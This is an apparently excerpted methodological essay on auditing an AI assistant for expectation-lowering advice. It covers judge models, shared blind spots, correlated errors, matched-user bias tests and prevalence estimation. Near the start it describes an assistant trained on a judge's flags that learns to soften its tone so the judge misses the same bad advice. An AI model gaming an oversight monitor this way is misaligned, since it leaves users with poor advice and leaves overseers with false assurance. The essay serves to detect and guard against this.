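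A developer might train the assistant by rewarding replies that the judge doesn't flag. In the invented table, making a blunt, expectation-lowering reply warmer without changing its advice cuts its chance of being flagged from 95% to 70%. Correcting the advice while staying blunt cuts it to 17%, so the training would reward better advice more than warmer wording. But softer wording may be much easier for the assistant to learn, since it works in every conversation and doesn't require knowing whether a university accepts an evening course. If the judge already misses an omission, the training wouldn't reward the assistant for fixing it.

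Suppose the training changes only the tone, and every reply becomes warm. The judge now flags 14,000 of the 20,000 true cases and 19,600 harmless conversations:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| True cases | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Conversations flagged | 65,000 | 33,600 |
| Precision | 25% | 42% |
| True cases missed | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The developer could report that flags had almost halved and that a larger share were correct, even though just as many users were getting advice that lowers their expectations. That advice would be harder for the judge to detect, and perhaps for the users too. Flag rates can also mislead without any training on the judge's flags, if one assistant is more polite than another. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant warn that differences in how readily models apologise can make the models appear to differ in safety when they do not.

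To guard against this, the developer should keep the audit's judge out of training. For each new version of the assistant, the auditor should repeat the tone test on replies written in that version's style and have coders label a fresh sample. If the judge flags fewer replies but the coders find as many true cases as before, the assistant has probably learned to phrase the same advice more gently.

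## Testing whether the judge shares the audited model's blind spots

A judge that isn't misled by tone can still miss a case because it agrees with the advice. Suppose the assistant and the judge both learned, from similar text and feedback, that a short certificate is the sensible plan for a manual worker in her late thirties. The assistant suggests one to the machine repairer, and the judge doesn't flag the reply because it has the same idea of what such a user can achieve. This is a shared blind spot, a kind of case the judge misses for the same reason the audited model produces it.

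Blind spots that the judge shares with the audited model are worse than scattered misses because the model may often produce the cases the judge misses. A judge could do well on every other kind of case and still miss much of the framing the auditor is trying to count.

### Leniency, self-preference and shared blind spots

Two other faults can look like a shared blind spot. A lenient judge passes too many bad replies, whoever wrote them. A judge with self-preference favours replies from its own model, or from related models, more than their quality justifies. An auditor can tell the three apart by having a person reword some of the assistant's replies without changing the advice. The miss rates below are invented examples for a judge from the same model family as the assistant.

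| Cause of the misses | Assistant steers the user to a certificate | A person gives the same advice | A person writes a reply with a different fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General leniency | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Self-preference | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Shared blind spot | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Rewording helps only if the cause is self-preference. A judge that shares the audited model's blind spot misses the advice no matter who words it. A real judge may have all three problems at once.

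Recent judges show self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. On average, a judge ranked its own model's answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked that same answer. All eight judges did this, with or without written grading criteria. Comparing ranks for the same answer cancels out differences in quality, but it also hides any error that all the judges share, such as overrating cautious advice to the same degree.

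Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, correct for a judge's leniency by dividing the rate at which it passes its own model's failures by the rate at which it passes failures from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Judges had to say whether a program would pass a given test, which the researchers could check by running the program. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, at 97%, but its ratio was about 20, compared with 0.97 for Gemma 12B.

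That ratio of 20 may arise because a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the program misunderstands it again when judging, rather than because the model likes its own style. The repeated misunderstanding would be a blind spot in the sense used here. Both explanations fit the ratio, and rewording a program without changing what it does would help show which is right.

*Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression to predict a judge's score from the human score for the same reply, with separate terms for the judge's general scoring level, its own replies and its model family's replies. An auditor could add a term for each form of the framing to test, for example, whether the judge is lenient toward omissions regardless of which model wrote them.

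### What a second judge can add

The obvious remedy is a second judge, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes. If two judges each miss a share $m$ of the true cases, and their misses have a correlation of $r$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + r\,m(1 - m)$$

With $m = 0.20$, this is 4% if the misses are independent, 12% if they correlate at 0.5, and 20% if they coincide. For the 20,000 true cases in the running example:

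| Correlation of misses | Both judges miss | Second judge adds | Total estimated from the overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 800 | 3,200 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 17,778 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0 | 16,000 |

The last column estimates the total number of true cases with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The auditor multiplies the numbers of true cases that each judge found and divides by the number that both found. The estimate is correct if the judges miss cases independently, but if they miss the same cases, it only equals the number they found. So when a second judge finds no new cases, the auditor can't tell whether the first judge found them all or both missed the same ones.

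A second judge also adds false flags. If the auditor counts a conversation when either judge flags it, and the judges' errors are independent, sensitivity rises from 80% to 96% but precision falls from 25% to 17%.

For more than two judges, researchers often report the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)r}$$

The result is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would be as precise as that of the $n$ actual judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, defines $r$ as the average correlation between judges' *errors*, having marked each verdict as right or wrong against a human majority label. For nine models it was 0.391, so

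$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

With the same average correlation, no number of judges could provide more than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, effective votes.

The definition of $r$ matters because two excellent judges agree on nearly everything. An auditor who correlated their verdicts would conclude that one of them was redundant, even if their few mistakes never overlapped. In a scan for something rare, the auditor should also calculate $r$ separately for true cases and harmless conversations. The judge in the running example makes 49,000 false flags and misses only 4,000 cases, so a single $r$ for both groups would mostly reflect the false flags.

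The number of effective votes doesn't measure accuracy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) use the same formula in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and caution that the result doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

### How similar models' mistakes are

There is good evidence that language models make similar mistakes, although none of it concerns expectation-lowering framing. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

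Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same provider as the judge, because the judge accepted any wrong answer it would also have given. A judge that would have suggested the certificate could likewise fail to flag the reply to the machine repairer.

The third task, in which twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, is closer to an audit of advice. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from a human rating had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure may be too high, because an odd human rating would make every model appear to make the same error.

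In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues asked nine judges to mark 39 models' free-text answers to hard exam questions, without giving the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. Among 130 models, the mistakes of the more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

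Kohli's nine judges had a more abstract task: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those items may have had more than one defensible answer. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer, the nine judges' votes were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

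*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) comes closest to the format of an audit, because its judges applied written criteria to texts that included chatbots' replies about health. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with a different type of judge, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. When one such judge, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated those errors too. On criteria with ordered levels, such as ratings of quality, the judges agreed more with each other than with people. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy human labels or unwritten rating conventions could also produce that pattern.

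Auditors often look to another provider for an independent judge. The evidence that this helps is mixed:

| Source and task | Same provider | Different providers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kohli, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, which of two responses is better | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, relevance of a passage to a query | 0.40 to 0.48 | 0.38 |
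| Balasubramanian and colleagues, toxicity of a comment | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, accuracy of a summary | 0.10 to 0.32 | 0.11 |

The first two rows give correlations between errors. The other three come from a conference poster for *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026). An Ising model gives each pair of judges a number for how strongly their votes are linked once the right answer is fixed. These numbers aren't correlations, so they can be compared only within a row. In eight of nine comparisons, votes were more strongly linked between judges from the same provider than between judges from different providers. The exception was a pair of DeepSeek models judging summaries, at 0.098 compared with 0.111 across providers.

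The strongest current models may be especially likely to share errors. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. But the small models were right 66% of the time, and adding them to a panel of six leading models raised its majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just the three models named above reached 93.3%.

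A better way of combining votes can help when judges disagree. Balasubramanian and colleagues' method, which accounts for dependence between judges, was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote. Kohli found much smaller gains from other methods. None of these methods is likely to catch the machine repairer's conversation if every judge votes "no flag" on it, just as they would on a harmless one.

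### Tests for a shared blind spot

An auditor can look for shared blind spots with four tests, each giving stronger evidence than the one before. The first uses a judge from another provider, and the last has people read what the judge didn't flag.

The auditor can run another provider's judge on the same conversations with the same codebook, then have coders read a sample of the conversations that only one judge flagged. This costs little and is worth doing whenever the judge and the assistant are related models, as they were when Claude models judged Claude.ai conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* did a similar check by swapping judges, which barely changed the ranking of models. If the new judge finds almost no true cases that the first one missed, the first judge probably has no large blind spot specific to its provider, though both judges may still miss the same things. The auditor should choose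 the second judge by its errors on human-labelled true cases, because the provider's name is a poor guide to those errors.

Seeded cases test the judge without relying on a second model's opinion. The judge should receive them mixed with real conversations. People should write them, because a language model asked for expectation-lowering replies would probably write the kinds it recognises, which a similar judge is most likely to catch. People with relevant experience can supply cases that models overlook. For example, an admissions officer knows which applicants wrongly believe they don't qualify, and a tenants' adviser knows which rights people tend not to use.

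Each seeded case also needs a matching harmless case, or a judge that flags everything would pass. If the judge flags 90 of 100 seeded cases and few of the harmless ones, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 83% to 94%. That estimate applies only to the kinds of seeded case their writers thought of, in the proportions they chose, and the assistant's own replies may be subtler.

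An auditor can generate thousands of expectation-lowering replies in the audited model's usual style by prompting or training a copy of the model to lower expectations deliberately. The copy and the original are then given the same users' requests. The instruction has to describe the behaviour concretely, for instance "when a user without a degree asks about getting one, suggest a short certificate and don't mention part-time study". With an instruction like "lower the user's expectations", the replies would depend on the copy's interpretation of the phrase, which could have the same gap as the judge's. For the same reason, people should write any training examples.

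The altered assistant won't follow its instruction every time, so coders still need to label a sample. If they find the framing in 30% of its replies, a judge with the running example's sensitivity and specificity should flag 27.5% of them all. If the judge flags only 12%, and its false-flag rate hasn't changed, it is finding about 28% of the true cases. Passing this test shows that the judge can detect this behaviour when a model does it fluently across many requests, but not that the unaltered assistant lowers expectations in the same way.

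Human reading of unflagged conversations is the strongest test because it can reveal kinds of cases that nobody thought to write or train for. Coders read a random sample of conversations that the judge didn't flag, mixed with some that it did, without knowing which are which. In the running example, 4,000 of the 935,000 unflagged conversations are true cases, or about 4 in 1,000, so the sample has to be large. If the coders find few missed cases, the result puts an upper limit on how many the judge misses in real use, by the coders' standard, but it can't rule out a blind spot that the coders share.

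*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) shows how much human reviewers can uncover by reading whole transcripts. The transcripts came from an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, with a language-model judge and an automatic pass-or-fail check on each conversation. In one batch, the automatic check had caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems the reviewers found. In another, it had caught none of 23 confirmed defects. The pooled estimate of the share caught was about 18%, which the researchers treat only as a rough guide because they counted different things in different batches.

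In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes describing a problem with the cart or with confirming an order, so a shared blind spot was not the cause. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The automatic check didn't use those scores, and failed a conversation only if the software crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

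An auditor who finds many missed cases should therefore read the judge's notes before replacing the judge. If the note on the machine repairer's conversation reads "didn't mention part-time study" but the label is "no flag", the judge detected the omission. The auditor should then change the labels or the rule for turning notes into flags, and rerun the test.

### Can explicit criteria make up for a shared blind spot?

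One argument for same-family judges is that recognising a fault is easier than avoiding it. People catch mistakes in a colleague's draft that they often make themselves, particularly with a checklist. An assistant answering the machine repairer has to consider courses, costs and encouragement at once, while the judge only has to check whether the reply left out a feasible option. The results on explaining denied requests give this argument some support, since a narrower question made two judges far more accurate.

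Written criteria don't guarantee a fair judge, but some judges treat their own model's failures much like those of other models. Pombal and colleagues gave judges rules as plain as "no commas". Eleven of 12 judges passed their own model's failures more often than those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On health advice, where the criteria require more interpretation, GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.54 and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71. A ratio below 1 means the judge was harder on its own replies than on others'. The reference judgments for health advice came from a majority vote of five models, so they can't reveal errors that most of the five share.

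The auditor can test the argument directly. Suppose people find 200 expectation-lowering replies by the audited model, without using the judge to select them, and write 200 others with the same mix of faults. A same-family judge and an outside judge then label all 400 from the codebook. These results are invented:

| | Audited model's replies flagged | People's replies flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same-family judge, if the argument is right | 80% | 80% |
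| Same-family judge, if it is wrong | 55% | 80% |
| Outside judge | 80% | 80% |

The outside judge checks whether the two sets are equally difficult. If the same-family judge flags 55% of the audited model's replies and 80% of the others, the 25-point gap has a 95% interval of about 16 to 34 points. If the rates are equal, the interval is still about 8 points either way, so the test can't rule out a small weakness. Running the same-family judge again without the codebook would show whether the criteria affect how many replies it flags. If it flags 55% of the audited model's replies without the codebook and 80% with it, the criteria made the difference.

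Equal rates don't rule out a shared blind spot, because both judges could miss the same fault in both sets. The auditor should also read the cases that both judges missed. If these are mostly omissions, or mostly involve older users or users without degrees, the judges probably share a blind spot, even if their overall sensitivity is 80%.

Even when the codebook includes an instruction to look for missing options, the judge still has to decide which options are feasible. If it treats an engineering degree as unrealistic for a 38-year-old machine repairer, it can follow every instruction and still find no realistic option missing from the reply.

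To find out why the judge missed a case, the auditor can add a short expert note, such as "the university accepts this course and offers the degree part-time", and run the judge again. If the judge now flags the reply, it either lacked that fact or overlooked it in the conversation. If it still doesn't flag the reply, it has the facts it needs but sets lower expectations for the user than those facts support. Adding more facts is unlikely to fix that, so people should review such conversations themselves.

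## Comparing the advice given to matched users

Even a careful reader can't detect some lowered expectations from a single conversation. Suppose a student with good grades asks where to apply, and the assistant recommends a cheap local college that teaches her subject. The advice looks reasonable. It becomes evidence of lowered expectations only if the assistant recommends a more selective college to an equally qualified student from a richer family.

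Users can't compare their advice with what a matched user received, because each sees only one reply. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) describes the advice that models gave to male and female job candidates as "individually plausible yet systematically different". The paper notes that employers usually have the data to compare their offers to men and women, but a candidate never sees what an identical candidate of the other sex was told.

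### How a matched-user audit works

The auditor creates matched users, who send the same request and differ only in one personal attribute:

1. Write a request that includes the facts relevant to the answer, such as grades, budget and location.
2. Make two versions that differ in one attribute. A version can state the attribute ("I'm from a low-income family") or imply it through a name or a way of writing.
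3. Send each version many times in separate conversations, because an assistant's answers vary from run to run.
4. Compare an outcome that needs no judge, such as the salary suggested, the university's published rank or the number of options offered.

The fourth step makes the audit useful for checking a judge. It uses a program to read the salary from each reply, so the result isn't affected by any bias toward low expectations of a user that the judge may share with the assistant.

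### Advice about education

Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, built 360 profiles from three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities. Each user asked for three universities with master's programmes "where I have a good chance of acceptance". Three small models from 2023 and 2024 answered every prompt ten times. The researchers scored each university from 0 to 1 by its place in a world ranking, with these averages:

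| Model | "High-class" background | "Low-class" background |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.65 | 0.55 |

On this scale, a university ranked about 44th scores 0.96 and one ranked about 513th scores 0.57. Unranked universities score zero, so a few of them can lower an average considerably.

The basic prompt gave no grades or budget, so the models may have guessed that a poorer user needed somewhere cheaper. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such missing facts matter. Six models, mostly from 2025, played a school counsellor and chose one of four answers to each question about a pupil. On plans for after graduation, models given only a socioeconomic label rated low-income pupils 0.59 points lower on a four-point scale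 than "a student", and affluent pupils 0.39 points higher. Across several kinds of decision, the average effect of a socioeconomic label fell from 0.31 to 0.08 once the prompt included average grades and attendance. GPT-5.2 was the least biased model overall, and Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest gap between rich and poor pupils.

The gaps that Shailya and colleagues found may therefore be larger than those for a user who states her marks, as the machine repairer did. An audit that omits qualifications mostly measures a model's assumptions about users who provide little information. This is still useful, since many real users give few details.

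A third study, *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2025), points the other way. In it, four small open models from 2024 acted as admissions officers for 60 American universities and made millions of decisions about 30,000 synthetic applicants. Among applicants with the same level of academic performance, those eligible for a fee waiver had 1.86 to 5.87 times the odds of admission of those who weren't, depending on the model. Applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college had a similar advantage.

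This study and the one by Shailya and colleagues both used small Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, though not always the same versions. Similar models can apparently favour a poor applicant when choosing for a university, yet suggest less prestigious universities when advising her. A developer who tests an assistant only as a selector therefore can't assume that its advice is fair, and an auditor shouldn't assume which group will be given less ambitious goals.

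### Advice about pay

Born and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, users stated their gender in 6,000 open-ended requests for help negotiating a job offer, and the salaries suggested to men were $2,408 higher on average. In the second, only names and pronouns signalled gender across 80,000 queries, and all four models suggested higher salaries for men. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915) and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594), with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between.

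The models also ranked 25 employment terms by priority. They tended to rank remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. These differences closely matched how 500 American adults rated the terms as suiting a caregiver or a breadwinner. A woman who follows this advice may never raise stock options, even though no sentence in the reply discourages her from doing so.

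*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov et al., 2025) found similar gaps in four models from 2024. Users asked what salary to request for a job in Denver and described themselves by sex, ethnicity or migrant status, and each model answered every version 30 times. Of 400 pairwise comparisons of descriptions, 111 showed a significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. A "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. The researchers chose those two descriptions because their attributes had the highest and lowest averages, so the result shows the extreme rather than the typical gap.

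In the same study, the models also answered exam questions while adopting personas based on similar descriptions. Only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, and only 2 did after correcting for the number of tests. A model can therefore show almost no gap on a knowledge test and still give unequal advice.

Gaps appear to be smaller when users don't state who they are. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real conversations from a collection involving 1,396 people before identical salary questions. Llama 3 70B (2024) and Qwen3 32B (2025) suggested lower salaries to users who weren't White and to older users. Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men, the reverse of what Born and colleagues found. The largest average gap was just over $400. These users weren't strictly matched, because the earlier conversations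 differed in topic as well as style. Some people may also have stated their identity outright.

### Advice to users who disclose autism

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, a paper from the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025. Users asked "Should I do A or B?" in situations built around 12 stereotypes of autistic people, with or without a sentence disclosing autism.

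The largest effect was on social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining in 892 of 1,200 replies (74%) when the user disclosed autism, and in 186 of 1,200 (15.5%) when the user didn't. Across the six models, disclosure made a recommendation to decline about 2.4 times as likely. Disclosure changed the advice significantly for 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, often towards avoiding dates, confrontations and new experiences.

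The researchers also had users claim a stereotypical trait directly, for instance "I have poor social skills". If the models simply assumed that autistic users had these traits, disclosing autism and claiming the traits should have had similar effects. The match was often weak, so the stereotypes explain only part of the change in advice.

### Using a gap to test the judge

The auditor checks a judge by running it on both conversations in every matched pair, one at a time and in random order, without revealing that they are being compared. A judge could easily spot the difference if it saw the two replies side by side, but in a scan it reads only one. If outcomes differ between the matched users but the judge flags both groups at the same rate, it is missing the framing.

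In a hypothetical test, 1,000 pairs of school leavers ask where to apply. All have grades above a selective university's published standard and say that a scholarship will cover their costs anywhere. In each pair, one student mentions that her parents are surgeons, and the other that hers are cleaners. The outcome is whether the reply names at least one selective university. Given the students' grades and scholarships, the codebook would count a reply that names none as an omission.

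| | Surgeons' children | Cleaners' children |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replies that name a selective university | 900 | 600 |
| Replies that don't | 100 | 400 |
| Flags expected from the running example's judge | 125 | 350 |
| Flags from the judge being tested | 125 | 130 |

The assistant leaves out selective universities 30 percentage points more often for the cleaners' children. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, the gap in its flag rates should be

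$$(Se + Sp - 1) \times 30 = (0.80 + 0.95 - 1) \times 30 = 22.5 \text{ points}$$

The judge being tested produces a gap of only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2.4 to 3.4. The gap is small because the judge misses most of the omissions affecting cleaners' children. It flagged 100 of those 400 omissions, compared with 80 of the 100 affecting surgeons' children. Its sensitivity is therefore 25% for cleaners' children and 80% for surgeons' children, while its false-flag rate is 5% for both. An auditor who looked only at the flags would conclude that the assistant treats the two groups almost equally.

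The auditor can find the cause by swapping the requests, much as in the test for a double standard among coders. The auditor removes any mention of the parents from the 400 replies, then runs the judge on them again with requests in which the user's parents are surgeons. If the judge now flags 80% of the replies, its ratings reflect the same lower expectations of cleaners' children as the assistant's advice. If it still flags 25%, something in the replies, such as warm remarks about staying close to home, makes the omissions harder to detect.

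A judge may miss a gap in outcomes because the gap is too small to detect in single replies. In the second study by Born and colleagues, the largest salary gap for any model was 0.56 standard deviations. If salaries follow a bell curve in each group, someone guessing from one suggested salary whether it went to a man or a woman would be right about 61% of the time at best. No judge could reliably flag such replies one by one. Coders should read a sample the way the judge does. If they can't identify the lower advice either, the auditor should report the gap itself rather than rely on flags to reveal it.

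Flag rates can also differ between users who get the same outcomes. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of career advice from GPT-4 and LLaMA, was designed to detect cases where two users get similar recommendations but one gets them with less confidence or more caution. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026), cues such as caste, gender and district changed both the figures in financial advice and its framing. When only the flag rates differ, the cause may be a real difference in framing or only the judge's reaction to the user's background. Swapping the requests helps to separate these two causes as well.

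### Gaps that mislead, and discouragement without a gap

The attribute that the auditor varies may justify different advice. A student with little money may need a cheaper university, which is why the school leavers in the example all have a scholarship. The auditor can't solve this problem for autism by adding a similar fact. Some of the 11 autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed found the cautious advice affirming, and others found it infantilizing. *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* (Petrova, 2026) quotes Eugenia Rho, one of the researchers: "One user's bias could be another user's personalization." Whether the caution is warranted depends on the individual, so auditors can't determine it from the gap in advice and need criteria for it in the codebook.

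Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average preference to someone who has stated none is discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They are answering one defence of the gaps in pay advice, which is that women may, on average, care more about flexible hours and a model that has learned this is making a sensible guess. They add that preferences depend partly on the working conditions people expect, citing research in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms moved closer together once people saw the long-term cost in pay. Their argument is persuasive for a user who has said nothing about her family, but it would not apply to one who has asked for shorter hours.

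Constructed users also differ from real ones. Wohn and colleagues' constructed users disclosed autism in one sentence and offered two choices, whereas a real person might describe particular needs and ask an open question. Names can suggest class or age as well as gender. An audit with constructed users can show that an assistant treats two users differently, but not how often real users receive the worse advice. The auditor can come closer to measuring that by changing one detail in each of a set of real requests, used with permission.

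If an assistant discourages everyone equally, comparing groups will show no gap. Had the assistant in the example named a selective university to only 600 students in each group, the gap would be zero, but 800 well-qualified students would have missed the option. A developer could even close the original gap by giving the surgeons' children worse advice. Adamczyk and colleagues' neutral "student" helps to show which group's advice shifted, although the advice to that student could also set expectations too low. The auditor should therefore report each group's result as well as the gap, and compare the groups' results with an outside standard such as published entry requirements.

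## Estimating prevalence and reporting the result

The judge in the running example flags 6.5% of conversations when the true rate is 2%. False flags raise the flagged rate by 4.9 percentage points, and missed cases lower it by only 0.4.

This imbalance is typical when the thing being counted is rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks a policy. They calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a false-flag rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the measured share would be 90% too high. Missed cases can lower the estimate only by a limited amount, but the relative error from false flags grows as the true share falls.

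### Correcting the flag rate

The flag rate $f$ has two parts, the true cases that the judge finds and the harmless conversations that it wrongly flags:

$$f = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

Solving for the prevalence $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.065 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.015}{0.75} = 0.02$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating disease prevalence from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. Dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator, so the correction becomes unstable as the judge gets worse.

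Even with a judge this good, the corrected estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the auditor takes the specificity to be 0.96 instead of 0.95, the estimate rises to 3.3%. At 0.94 it falls to 0.7%, and at 0.93 it is negative.

Few audits could measure specificity that precisely. With 200 harmless conversations labelled by people, the standard error of the specificity is about 1.5 points. This produces a standard error of 2.0 points in the estimated prevalence, as large as the prevalence itself. To reduce the error in prevalence to 0.25 points, people would have to label about 13,000 harmless conversations. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less. With 100 true cases, the standard error of the sensitivity is 4 points, but this adds only about 0.1 points of uncertainty to the prevalence. Dobi and colleagues likewise use the number of harmless items they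 need to decide how much content people should check.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for dividing a calibration set between true cases and harmless conversations. For the running example, the rule gives about seven harmless conversations for each true case. An exact calculation gives about 27, because the rule substitutes the flag rate for prevalence, which works for a nearly perfect judge but not here. The difference hardly matters in practice. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 0.97 points under the rule and 0.93 with the exact ratio, compared with 1.27 for an equal split.

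*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) had a model label 2,977 British police incident logs for signs that someone involved was vulnerable. Correcting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimated share of "uncertain" logs from 17.3% to 5.7%. The intervals stayed wide, partly because the human sample was small. An auditor who lets the judge use a "can't tell" label should expect many of those labels to be wrong too.

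### Starting from the human labels

*Prediction-powered estimation* starts from the rate that coders find in a random calibration set, then uses the judge to adjust for the luck of the draw. Suppose coders find 24 true cases in 1,000 random conversations, or 2.4%. The judge flags 7.5% of those conversations, compared with 6.5% of the whole million. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly too many suspicious conversations, and the basic version subtracts the whole difference:

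$$2.4\% + (6.5\% - 7.5\%) = 1.4\%$$

That adjustment is too large for this judge, because most of its flags are wrong. A flagged conversation is a true case 24.6% of the time and an unflagged one 0.43% of the time, so ten extra flagged conversations should mean only about 2.4 extra true cases. A tuned version multiplies the adjustment by the difference between those rates, 0.24, and gives an estimate of 2.2%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for yes-or-no labels and a large random calibration set, no comparable method is more precise than the tuned version.

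The auditor can also have people label separate random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, then weight each result by that group's share of the total:

$$0.065 \times 0.246 + 0.935 \times 0.0043 = 0.016 + 0.004 = 0.02$$

This follows the same idea as the tuned method, except that the auditor chooses how many flagged and unflagged conversations people read. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 65 flagged conversations.

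The table compares the methods when people label 1,000 conversations and the judge has the running example's error rates. The first four rows follow from the variance formulas Chen and colleagues give.

| Method | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval around 2% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels only, random sample | 0.44 points | 1.1% to 2.9% |
| Rogan–Gladen, random sample | 0.94 points | 0.2% to 3.8% |
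| Prediction-powered, basic | 0.71 points | 0.6% to 3.4% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.40 points | 1.2% to 2.8% |
| 500 flagged and 500 unflagged | 0.30 points | 1.4% to 2.6% |

Two of the four methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. For all seven judges they tried, human votes alone gave a more precise estimate than the same number of votes used for a Rogan–Gladen correction, although the judge helped on an easier benchmark.

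Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately makes the best use of the judge, because 1,000 human labels become about as informative as 2,170 from a random sample. The judge could label just 50,000 of the million conversations, chosen at random, and the standard error of the prevalence estimate would still be about 0.30 points.

### Why missed cases are expensive to count

The weak point of this method is the unflagged sample. Coders should expect to find about two true cases among 500 unflagged conversations, and 12% of such samples would contain none. If they find two, the 95% interval for the share of unflagged conversations that are true cases runs from 0.05% to 1.4%, or from about 450 to 13,400 missed cases in the full set. The judge's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 97%. Coders would have to read more than 23,000 unflagged conversations to find 100 missed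 cases.

With so few cases, the usual formula of plus or minus two standard errors is unreliable, so the last interval in the table is only a guide for planning. For the final result, the auditor should use a method designed for small counts.

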